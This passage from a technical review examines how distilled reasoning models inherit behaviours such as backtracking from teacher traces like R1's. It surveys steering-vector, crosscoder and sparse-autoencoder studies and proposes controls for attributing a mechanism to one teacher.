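Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, kept the teachers' traces separate but gave them different weights in training. If $L_k$ is the student's loss on teacher $k$'s trace for question $x$, the main part of the total loss is

$$L = \sum_k \alpha_k(x)\,L_k.$$

The weight $\alpha_k(x)$ rises if the trace agrees with the other teachers' traces and raises the probability the student assigns to the correct answer. It falls if the student assigns the text too low a probability. This idea is close to the informative alignment that Yang and colleagues measured.

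With four teachers, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 77.2 to 82.7 on MATH-500 and from 30.3 to 46.4 on GPQA-Diamond. Training a separate student for each teacher and averaging the students' parameters gave 81.6 and 37.9, although the two methods used different training settings. With a smaller student, simple averaging still improved on the base model, but its gains were smaller and less reliable than those from weighting, so interference reduced the improvement without causing a loss.

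### Which parts of a fingerprint carry the skill?

The teacher's choice of words seems to be the easiest part of a trace to replace. If students learn as well from "hold on" as from "wait", a developer could replace many of a teacher's characteristic phrases and keep most of the student's accuracy. It would also mean that a student can sound like R1 even if its ability doesn't come from R1's phrases.

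A teacher's decisions to check a result or try another approach are harder to separate from its skill. The synonym test kept all of these decisions, and TESSY let the student make some of them. Filtering out the R1-0528 traces that branched most raised scores, so a teacher can probably change direction too often. But the skill must involve more than the overall frequency and order of these moves, because the structures of gpt-oss and QwQ-32B worked equally well when another model filled in the steps.

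Students seem to need the detailed working most, especially on hard problems. Yun and colleagues also had an OpenAI model merge the three teachers' complete traces into one short solution. The merged solutions were correct for 91% of the problems, compared with 85% for the best complete traces, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 71.6 to 12.7 after training on them. Using a stronger model to merge the traces raised the score only to 17.3.

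The merged text lost the checks and false starts along with most of the intermediate steps, and it may also have taught the student to stop too early. A researcher could test which loss hurt the student's performance by keeping every calculation that leads to the answer and deleting only the changes of direction.

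## What mechanisms have been found inside distilled students, and who taught those students?

Interpretability researchers have found directions and features in distilled students' activations that affect backtracking, doubt and checking. The findings are fairly consistent across students, but nearly all of these students were distilled from R1.

### Steering vectors for backtracking and doubt

Venhoff and colleagues chose which behaviours to study by comparing 100 traces from R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. R1 more often expressed uncertainty, tested examples and backtracked. They then looked for steering vectors for these behaviours in three students: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The method has four steps:

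1. The students wrote traces for 500 tasks, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in them.
2. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the passages with a given label. They included the token just before each passage, since a model may settle on backtracking before it writes the first word.
3. They subtracted the average over all the traces and rescaled the result to the size of a typical activation.
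4. They estimated which layer's vector had the most effect on the student's next token, and used that one.

Before rescaling, the vector is

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} \bar{a}_i - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} a_j,$$

where $D_+$ is the set of traces that contain the behaviour and $D$ is the full set. $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation over the labelled passages in trace $i$, and $a_j$ is the average over the whole of trace $j$.

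Suppose an activation had only two numbers (in R1-Distill-Llama-8B it has 4,096). If the average is (3, 1) for backtracking passages and (1, 1) for all text, the difference is (2, 0). Rescaling it to the length of the overall average gives (1.41, 0). Adding this to an activation of (0.8, 1.2) gives (2.21, 1.2), which is closer to the backtracking average. Subtracting it gives (−0.61, 1.2).

For the last step, adding every candidate vector at every layer and running the model each time would be slow. The researchers used an approximation called attribution patching:

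$$\Delta L \approx u^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here $L$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change, and its gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation $a$. Using this method, the researchers chose layer 12 in the Llama student and layer 29 in the larger Qwen student for all three behaviours. They excluded early layers where the vectors closely matched individual tokens, because they wanted each vector to represent a behaviour rather than a word.

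On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a behaviour generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed in moderately similar directions, while most other pairs were less similar.

These results show that the vectors affect what the students write, but GPT-4o supplied the labels both for building the vectors and for judging their effects. If GPT-4o relied partly on words such as "Wait", the vectors may partly control wording. Each trace also stopped at 1,000 tokens, so the tests missed most of what happens in a long solution.

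The results from Llama and Qwen are also hard to compare because the two models' activations have different dimensions, so nobody can directly measure the angle between their backtracking vectors. The same method works in both students, but this doesn't show that they carry out the same computation.

### A backtracking direction from before the training

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of the backtracking vector in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had this student write traces for 300 prompts, then ran both it and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same text and calculated a vector from each.

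They took the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which was usually near the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this position worked better than ones from the backtracking passage itself, and layer 10 worked best. The researchers then added each vector to each model:

| Source of the vector | Effect on Llama-3.1-8B | Effect on R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
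| Llama-3.1-8B | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The base model's vector worked about as well in the student as the student's own vector. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

The vector does not seem to work simply by making "Wait" more likely. The researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each token, and found that the base model's layer-10 vector gave no significant boost to tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these tokens, but they were less effective for steering.

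This test covers only the vector's direct effect on the output. Later layers must still turn it into "Wait", because the student writes that word. So the direction seems to represent something that comes before the choice of word, such as doubt about the previous step, though the researchers did not establish what.

Ward, Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, already represented some feature of the text, and that training on R1-style traces repurposed this representation to trigger backtracking.

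However, the direction can't be the whole mechanism. It was active throughout the student's traces, including many places where the student didn't backtrack, and the student sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also increased the use of "Wait", though less than adding the vector did.

The researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", but this measure became less reliable as they steered harder. GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the flagged sentences were backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest strengths. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be backtracking, but some of the measured increase is probably extra "waits" without any change of approach.

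The teacher also influenced how the base model's direction was found. Llama-3.1-8B processed traces written by an R1 student, with labels marking where that student had backtracked. The experiment therefore shows that the base model could already represent something relevant in R1-style text. A different teacher might have taught it to respond to the same thing differently, or to ignore it.

### How much does training have to change?

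If students mostly reuse what their base models can already represent, a small change to a base model should be enough to make it reason like the teacher. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1,000 traces from R1. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an add-on less than 0.03% of the model's size. The add-on responds to one direction in the input of each matrix it adapts and changes the output along one direction.

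With the add-on, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning all the parameters. Across three benchmarks, the add-on recovered 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the model is reusing existing abilities, because such a small add-on has little room for new ones.

Because each part of the add-on produces a single number per token, the researchers could look up which text activated it. One part responded consistently to "Wait", and others responded to mathematical symbols or to the numbering of atoms in molecules. Steering with these directions gave inconclusive results. A noticeable effect often required more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to backtrack regardless of what the direction was supposed to represent.

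Together with the effect of random noise in the Llama student, this suggests that R1's students may write "Wait" when something disturbs their activations. If so, steering a student towards backtracking is weaker evidence for a dedicated mechanism than it seems, unless researchers compare it with other disturbances of the same size. Ward, Lin and colleagues did this, and their vector had a much larger effect than any of the other disturbances.

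*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) extends the idea of reuse by trying to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from interpretable parts.

### Features that belong to the student

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for features without labelling behaviours first. They trained crosscoders on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B and 14B, each paired with its base model. Half of the text came from OpenThoughts-114K, which R1 generated, and the other half was general text.

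The students shared most features with their base models. Of the features found mainly in the students, some activated when the model questioned its own reasoning, often at the word "Wait", and others when it checked a calculation. Adding one feature made a student reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", while adding another made its traces shorter and more direct.

Baek and Tegmark also switched off features that were active at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This made the students much less likely to produce those words but had little effect on the base models. But they had chosen features that contributed more to the students' activations than to the base models', so a larger effect on the students was to be expected.

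#### Just before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They stopped the student's traces just before "wait" and estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the word's probability. They then examined the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it.

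The promoting features mostly responded to "wait" and "but". Adding them strongly often made the student repeat "wait" over and over, and subtracting them removed the word. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that many of these features affect only the word itself.

The suppressing features were more varied, and more of them were mainly specific to the student. Some activated at the end of a line of reasoning or at a final answer. Steering with them could make the student return to its first approach, express doubt or wrap up. Training on R1-style traces therefore seems to affect when a student continues or finishes, as well as when it writes "wait".

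The evidence for particular behaviours is weak, though. The researchers steered all 100 features on a single problem (find three prime numbers that add up to 100), and some of the results barely count as reasoning. One supposed example of recalling knowledge changed the subject to the week's news, and a supposed example of uncertainty mostly repeated "I don't know".

They also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems. The student solved 81 without steering, 79 to 84 with each of the three suppressing features, and 61 with the promoting feature. All four features made the typical answer 21–45% longer, so longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

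#### Features found through R1's vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They compared R1's traces with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and chose ten words typical of the traces that seemed to indicate reasoning. They then ranked the autoencoder's 65,536 features by how active they were around these words. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

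Steering with seven selected features raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, a gain of one to four of the 30 problems. But most of the 46 features made little difference on MATH-500. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

Galichin and colleagues report that these features are absent from the base model. This can be true even though Llama-3.1-8B was found to already have a direction for backtracking, which seems to conflict with it. The two studies looked at different layers (19 and 10), and a base model might represent the situation that leads to backtracking without having any feature for backtracking itself.

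A larger problem is that a search based on R1's words may find features that respond to those words rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined the same autoencoder. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text. This activated 77 of the features at least weakly when the traces came from R1, and 59 when they came from another set.

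For 20 of the remaining features in each set, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues got similar results with Gemma models, so the problem isn't limited to R1's students.

They chose their features differently from Galichin and colleagues, so their results don't directly refute the findings about the 46 features. Their standard is also strict, because a feature could respond to "wait" and still take part in backtracking. They tested features one at a time on 64-token passages, so they could have missed reasoning that involves many features or a long stretch of text.

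### From the reasoning to the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how the R1-Distill models Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B use a reasoning trace when writing the final answer. Skipping the trace lowered the students' accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 points and R1's by about 5.

Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different parts of the earlier text. In the middle layers of all three students, some heads focused on the beginning of the reasoning trace as the student began its answer, then moved forward through the trace as the student wrote. They often stopped near "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace had reached a solution and was about to check it. In one case, a new path through the trace started at a check that used neither word, so these heads may follow the structure of the solution as well as its vocabulary.

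Attention alone doesn't prove that the answer depends on the reasoning. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of questions such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and "Does a hexagon have 5 or 6 sides?" They transferred the activations at one reasoning token from the run on one question to the run on the other, and measured how far the student's preference moved towards the other answer. In one example the shift was about 0.5, where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch. The effect was stronger when the reasoning ended in the same format as the final answer, so part of it may come from the student simply copying the answer from its reasoning.

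This mechanism seems the least likely in this section to be specific to R1, because any student that reasons before answering must have a way to use what it has written. But the study didn't compare the students with their base models or with another teacher's students, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other reasoning models.

### One teacher behind seven studies

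| Study | Student | Teacher | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B | R1 | Steering vectors | Vectors change how often students backtrack, express doubt or test examples |
| Ward, Lin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1 | Steering vectors from student and base | A direction from the base triggers backtracking only in the student |
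| Ward, Riechers and Shai | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a small add-on | R1 | Reading the add-on's activations | A tiny change recovers most of the gain from training |
| Baek and Tegmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B and 14B | R1 | Crosscoders | Most features are shared, but some for self-reflection belong to the student |
| Troitskii and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1 | Crosscoder | Features before "wait" promote or suppress it |
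| Galichin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B in the main experiments | R1 | Sparse autoencoder | 46 features seem to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B | R1 | Attention and swapped activations | Some heads follow the trace while the student writes its answer |

"R1" here includes the unfinished version that generated the reasoning samples for the R1-Distill models. Ward, Riechers and Shai used a student from outside that family, but R1 also generated its training traces.

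The seven studies also provide less evidence than seven independent studies would. Five of them used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and only two applied the same method to both Llama and Qwen students. R1's traces also shaped the research tools. They were the source of the behaviours Venhoff and colleagues looked for, the ten words Galichin and colleagues searched with, and much of the text used to train the autoencoder and the Qwen crosscoders.

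If a mechanism appears in both Llama and Qwen students, it probably doesn't come from something peculiar to one base model. But it could still come from their shared teacher, because all the R1-Distill models trained on the same samples.

### General mechanisms or copied habits?

The mechanisms may be general, because similar methods find similar behaviours in students whose base models Meta and Alibaba developed separately. The backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B was also there before the model trained on any of DeepSeek's samples. A model that solves hard problems needs some way to recognise that a step may be wrong, so different students could plausibly build on similar representations. There is also some evidence from outside the R1-Distill family. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found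 that a direction for confidence affects backtracking in Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 as well as in an R1 student.

On the other hand, the students could have developed similar mechanisms because they learned to predict the same text. The training loss rewards a student for predicting R1's "Wait" whether or not it helps the answer, so every student had to learn to recognise when R1 writes it. The chemistry student lost its backtracking after training on Kimi K3's explanations, which also shows how much the behaviour depends on the training text.

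R1 itself has at least one internal quirk that seems to come from its phrasing. For *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter model and found features for backtracking and other behaviours. Goodfire reports that steering R1 works only if it begins after the model has written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this opening almost as part of the prompt. The students' traces often begin in a similar way, so they may have inherited the quirk, but Goodfire didn't test them.

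Both explanations could be right about different parts of the mechanism. The base model might supply a general signal that something is wrong, while the teacher's traces determine how the student responds. That would fit the Llama experiment, where the same direction had no effect on backtracking in the base model but a strong effect in the student. A student of gpt-oss-120b might then use a similar signal but write a short "Check" and carry on, whereas R1's students write "Wait" and try something else.

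## Do these mechanisms hold when the teacher or the training method changes?

The most direct test would be to train copies of one base model on traces from two teachers and compare the copies' activations. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Yang and colleagues trained five base models on traces from 11 teachers, but compared the students' scores rather than their activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder for gpt-oss-20b and an 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528, but the two models differ in architecture as well as training. Its training data consisted of ordinary web pages and chats, so the crosscoder may have missed features that matter mainly in long reasoning.

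The available evidence comes from studies that changed the training method, or changed the teacher along with other things. It suggests that quite different models have an internal confidence signal that affects backtracking, but that training changes how they use it.

### Can steering turn a base model into a reasoning model?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and three co-authors tried to make base models reason without changing their parameters. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning model trained from it determines when to steer. The method has four steps:

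1. The reasoning model writes traces for about 12,000 exam questions. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. It has only 5 to 15 features, so each one has to cover a broad type of step, such as applying a known formula.
2. The reasoning model writes another set of traces, this time for a varied mix of prompts. The base model processes these, and the researchers mark every position where the two models predict different next tokens.
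3. For each type of step, they train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at those positions. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
4. The hybrid then solves new problems. Where the two models predict the same token, it writes that token. Where they disagree, it finds the autoencoder feature most active in the reasoning model and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

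Suppose the text so far ends with "so the product is 132". The base model would write "The" next, but the reasoning model would write "Check", and the reasoning model's most active feature is the one for checking results. The hybrid adds the checking vector, and the base model then writes its own next token, which may or may not be "Check".

The researchers measured success by how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

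$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the base model solves 60% of the problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 75%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap between the other two.

The current version of the paper, from 2026, covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trained base models by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces. The results are averages over three sets of maths problems:

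| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Reinforcement learning | About 76% on average |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's samples | Almost none |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's samples | About 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | About 20% |

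The hybrids based on Open-Reasoner-Zero steered only about 5–12% of tokens. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

#### The earlier version reported much higher recovery

An earlier version of the paper gave very different figures for the larger students. These are its results on MATH-500:

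| Reasoning model | Base model's score | Hybrid's score | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

At that point, the researchers thought distillation might also mainly teach students when to use abilities they already have. They have since nearly reversed that view.

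A change in the method probably explains much of the drop. For each steered token, the earlier hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influenced which words the hybrid produced, as well as when to steer. In the current version, the trained network sets the strength instead.

The earlier hybrid also had a general steering vector that didn't depend on the type of step. With QwQ-32B, this vector alone raised the score from 63.4 to 76.8, which is 13.4 of the 21 points the hybrid gained. Choosing the type of step at random gave 77.8. So almost two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on using the right type of step at the right time, which was the proposed explanation for the gain.

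The percentages can also mislead when the gaps differ in size. The hybrids for the two smallest students gained about the same number of points (2.2 and 1.8), but one had a much smaller gap to close, so its percentage was five times as high. The table also lists two scores for the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so differences of a few points may come from the testing.

### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

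The best evidence that it does comes from the 32-billion-parameter models in the current version. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B all have Qwen2.5-32B as their base, so the base model's limits can't explain why the hybrid recovered far more of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The sparse autoencoders also found similarly clear types of step in all the models, so the researchers attribute the difference to the steering vectors. Consistent with this, vectors trained to imitate the Open-Reasoner-Zero models reached a much lower loss on new text.

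But low recovery shows only that a student learned something the hybrid can't reproduce, which needn't be a new reasoning mechanism. Some of what the student learned may be mathematical knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 27.8 to 79.8 after training on DeepSeek's samples, many of which were maths. A vector that makes the base model check its work can't supply a theorem the model never learned.

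The style of the traces is another possible cause. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it wrote, so it may stay close to its base model's style. A distilled student has to learn another model's style, and a dozen or so vectors may be too few to reproduce it. QwQ-32B's result fits this explanation. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning, but only after fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and the hybrid recovered no more for it than for the large R1 students.

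A small change can reproduce more of the effect of R1's traces than the hybrid's vectors did if it acts throughout the model. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a tiny add-on with R1's traces, and it recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning. Unlike the hybrid's vectors, it changed many matrices, and its effect varied with each token's activations. This result makes the hybrid's low scores weaker evidence for new mechanisms. It doesn't show that the R1-Distill models learned nothing new, because the experiment used far fewer traces than DeepSeek did.

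A student may also learn a new response to a signal its base model already has. This would explain why the backtracking direction from Llama-3.1-8B triggered backtracking in the R1 student but not in Llama-3.1-8B itself. The hybrid would then fail because it steers the base model, which hasn't learned the response. Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined.

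All four distilled students learned from DeepSeek's samples, so the results can't show whether low recovery is typical of distillation or specific to this teacher. Recovery might be higher with a teacher closer to the student's base model.

### Do vectors from reinforcement learning work in related models?

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that reinforcement learning can work through small changes. The study froze each model's parameters and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. With these vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9 on six maths tests, compared with 43.8 after full training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8, compared with 26.4.

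Sinii and colleagues then transferred the vectors between versions of the same model. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the model's own, 0 means no gain, and a negative number means they made the model worse.

| Model receiving the vectors | From the base version | From the instruction-following version | From the maths version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
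| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-following | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-following | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-following | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

Vectors taken from another model helped in 13 of 14 cases but kept more than half of their effect in only four. They usually worked better when moved from a base model to its instruction-following version than the other way round. Further training seems to preserve some of the directions a base model uses, but not reliably.

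Some of what transfers may have little to do with reasoning. The models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7 without vectors. When it always chose the most probable token, it scored 21.5, closing about 70% of the gap to its score with vectors. The vectors may therefore help partly by making the model's choices less random. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer worked largely by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three-quarters of that vector's gain.

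These transfers were between models from the same family and used no teacher's traces. They support the idea that related models share useful directions, but they can't show whether students of R1 and gpt-oss would share them too.

### Confidence and backtracking in three models

Cheng and colleagues compared models with different base models and training. They counted answer proposals, the points in a trace where a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. The models averaged 6 to 10 proposals per trace, but 84–89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, so most of this "backtracking" led back to the same result.

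To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted each trace after an answer proposal and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Steering along this direction changed the ratings, as expected, but also changed the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But".

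The table shows that change in percentage points. The last column gives the correlation between how far a model's activations pointed in the confidence direction and whether the model stopped at that answer.

| Model | Source of reasoning traces | Later reinforcement learning | Steering towards doubt | Steering towards confidence | Correlation with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | No | +40 | −34 | 0.00 |
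| Olmo 3 32B Think | Mainly QwQ-32B and R1 | Yes | +36 | −22 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | Unclear | Yes | +42 | −22 | 0.64 |

Steering affected backtracking in all three models. When the researchers kept steering towards confidence after a model proposed an answer partway through a trace, the rest of the trace was about 1,300 tokens shorter on average. Steering towards doubt made it about 2,500 tokens longer.

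The confidence direction also seems to be more than a preference for particular words. Cheng and colleagues found another direction by contrasting answers at which the models stopped with answers at which they continued. This direction also affected backtracking, but it barely changed the confidence ratings and was almost perpendicular to the confidence direction. It was linked to words such as "However" and "But", whereas the confidence direction in Olmo 3 was linked to words such as "questionable" and "flawless".

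The confidence direction predicted stopping in Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B but not in the R1 student, although steering worked at least as well in the student. A direction can therefore change a model's behaviour when researchers steer along it, even if it does not normally determine that behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. Such an effect would fit the results, but three models are too few to establish it, especially since they also differ in base model and training data.

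The study is good evidence that a link between confidence and backtracking isn't limited to the R1-Distill models. It is weaker evidence that the link is independent of the teacher, because Olmo 3 also trained on R1's traces and Qwen3-32B may have had a teacher too. All three models write "Wait" or a similar word after many of their answers. The study didn't include a student of gpt-oss, whose traces have a different style.

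### Does a student attend to the same sentences as its teacher?

If a student and its teacher focus on the same parts of a trace, the student may have learned this from the teacher, or both may respond to something obvious in the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these explanations by testing a student before and after training. The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B.

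Some attention heads repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences rather than spreading attention across the trace. These heads were identified separately in each model. Both models then processed the same 128 traces from the teacher, and each sentence's score was the amount of attention it received through these heads from later parts of the trace.

They compared how the two models ranked the sentences. They also measured the overlap between the models' top-five lists, dividing the number of sentences on both lists by the number on at least one list.

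| Traces | Student | Rank correlation with teacher | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Before training | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| MATH | After training | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Before training | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | After training | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Most of the agreement existed before the student trained on any of the teacher's traces. On MATH, training increased the top-five overlap from roughly 2.5 shared sentences to 3.

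Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits its teacher's key sentences. The increase in agreement is consistent with this, but it could also come from the student becoming more familiar with long reasoning in general. Training a copy of Llama-3.2-3B on a different teacher's traces would have helped separate these explanations, since its agreement with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B might have risen just as much. Agreement was already high before training, which suggests that much of this attention pattern depends on the text or on abilities common to language models, rather than on the teacher.

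### One student with three related teachers

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the missing experiment. It trained copies of one R1 student with three different teachers. The student wrote the traces itself and the teacher scored every token, so unlike in ordinary distillation, the student never trained on text written by the teacher.

The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. Another, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, was larger and also had further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was a larger model trained on the same DeepSeek samples as the student.

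For each teacher, the researchers trained a crosscoder on three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. A crosscoder normally gives each feature one activation for all its models together, which can't show whether the student's use of the feature has changed. Yu and colleagues therefore put the same version of the student in both student positions and kept the teacher's activations fixed:

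$$z_s = \text{enc}(h_s, h_s, h_T).$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_T$ are the activations of the chosen student version and the teacher, and $z_s$ gives the features active in that version. Comparing $z_s$ on the same text before and after training shows which features become active more or less often in the student.

| Teacher | Common features whose use changed by less than 20% | Features for words such as "Wait", "So" and "maybe" among the 50 most changed |
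|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 98.2% | 6 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 99.6% | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 0 |

None of the students gained a new feature. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly theirs, and these didn't pass to their students. Training mostly made small changes to how often the students used features they already had.

The teacher still affected which features changed. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, close to the 34% difference between the original student and the teacher. Its feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became 42% more active, compared with 52% in the teacher. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the student barely changed, perhaps because both models had already learned from the same samples.

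So even closely related teachers can change the same student's internal use of "Wait" in different ways. But all three teachers belong to the R1-Distill family or were developed from it. Each comparison also had its own crosscoder, so the researchers couldn't match every feature directly across the three students.

#### When the student does train on the teacher's text

Yu and colleagues also studied ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, which developers sometimes use to prepare a student for this kind of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on traces from a Qwen3-4B base model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning again added no features.

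The preparation changed how the student used its existing features, and these changes affected accuracy. Adding the feature changes to the activations of a student without the preparation raised its average score on three maths tests from 18.6 to 21.3, close to the prepared student's 21.9. Removing them from the prepared student lowered its score to 19.2. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features lowered the unprepared student's score to 15.9.

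These results seem to conflict with *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which used separate crosscoders to compare fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models with their base. Most features were shared in both comparisons, but the features specific to one model differed strikingly between the two training methods. According to Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning produced many new features in that study, where the training text came from a separate, stronger model. In their own experiment, the teacher was closely related to the student and wrote about the same maths questions the student later trained on.

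The choice of teacher may therefore affect whether fine-tuning adds features or only adjusts existing ones, though the two studies differ in other ways too. The teacher can also affect the direction of the adjustment. After fine-tuning on the Qwen3-4B teacher's traces, the student's features for "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" were active less often on the same text, and a feature for setting out a plan step by step was active more often. By contrast, training on R1's traces made Qwen2.5-32B write words like "Wait" far more often.

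## How can a researcher test whether a mechanism comes from one teacher?

A researcher can train copies of one base model on several teachers' traces and compare the resulting students' activations. The training is fairly simple, but the comparison requires careful controls. Two students of the same teacher can differ internally, and a mechanism shared by students of different teachers can come from their base model.

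### Four possible origins

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for backtracking in a student of R1. It could have come from:

- the base model, which had the direction before it trained on any traces
- training on long reasoning, whichever model wrote it
- R1's traces in particular
- the random seed, which sets the order of the training data

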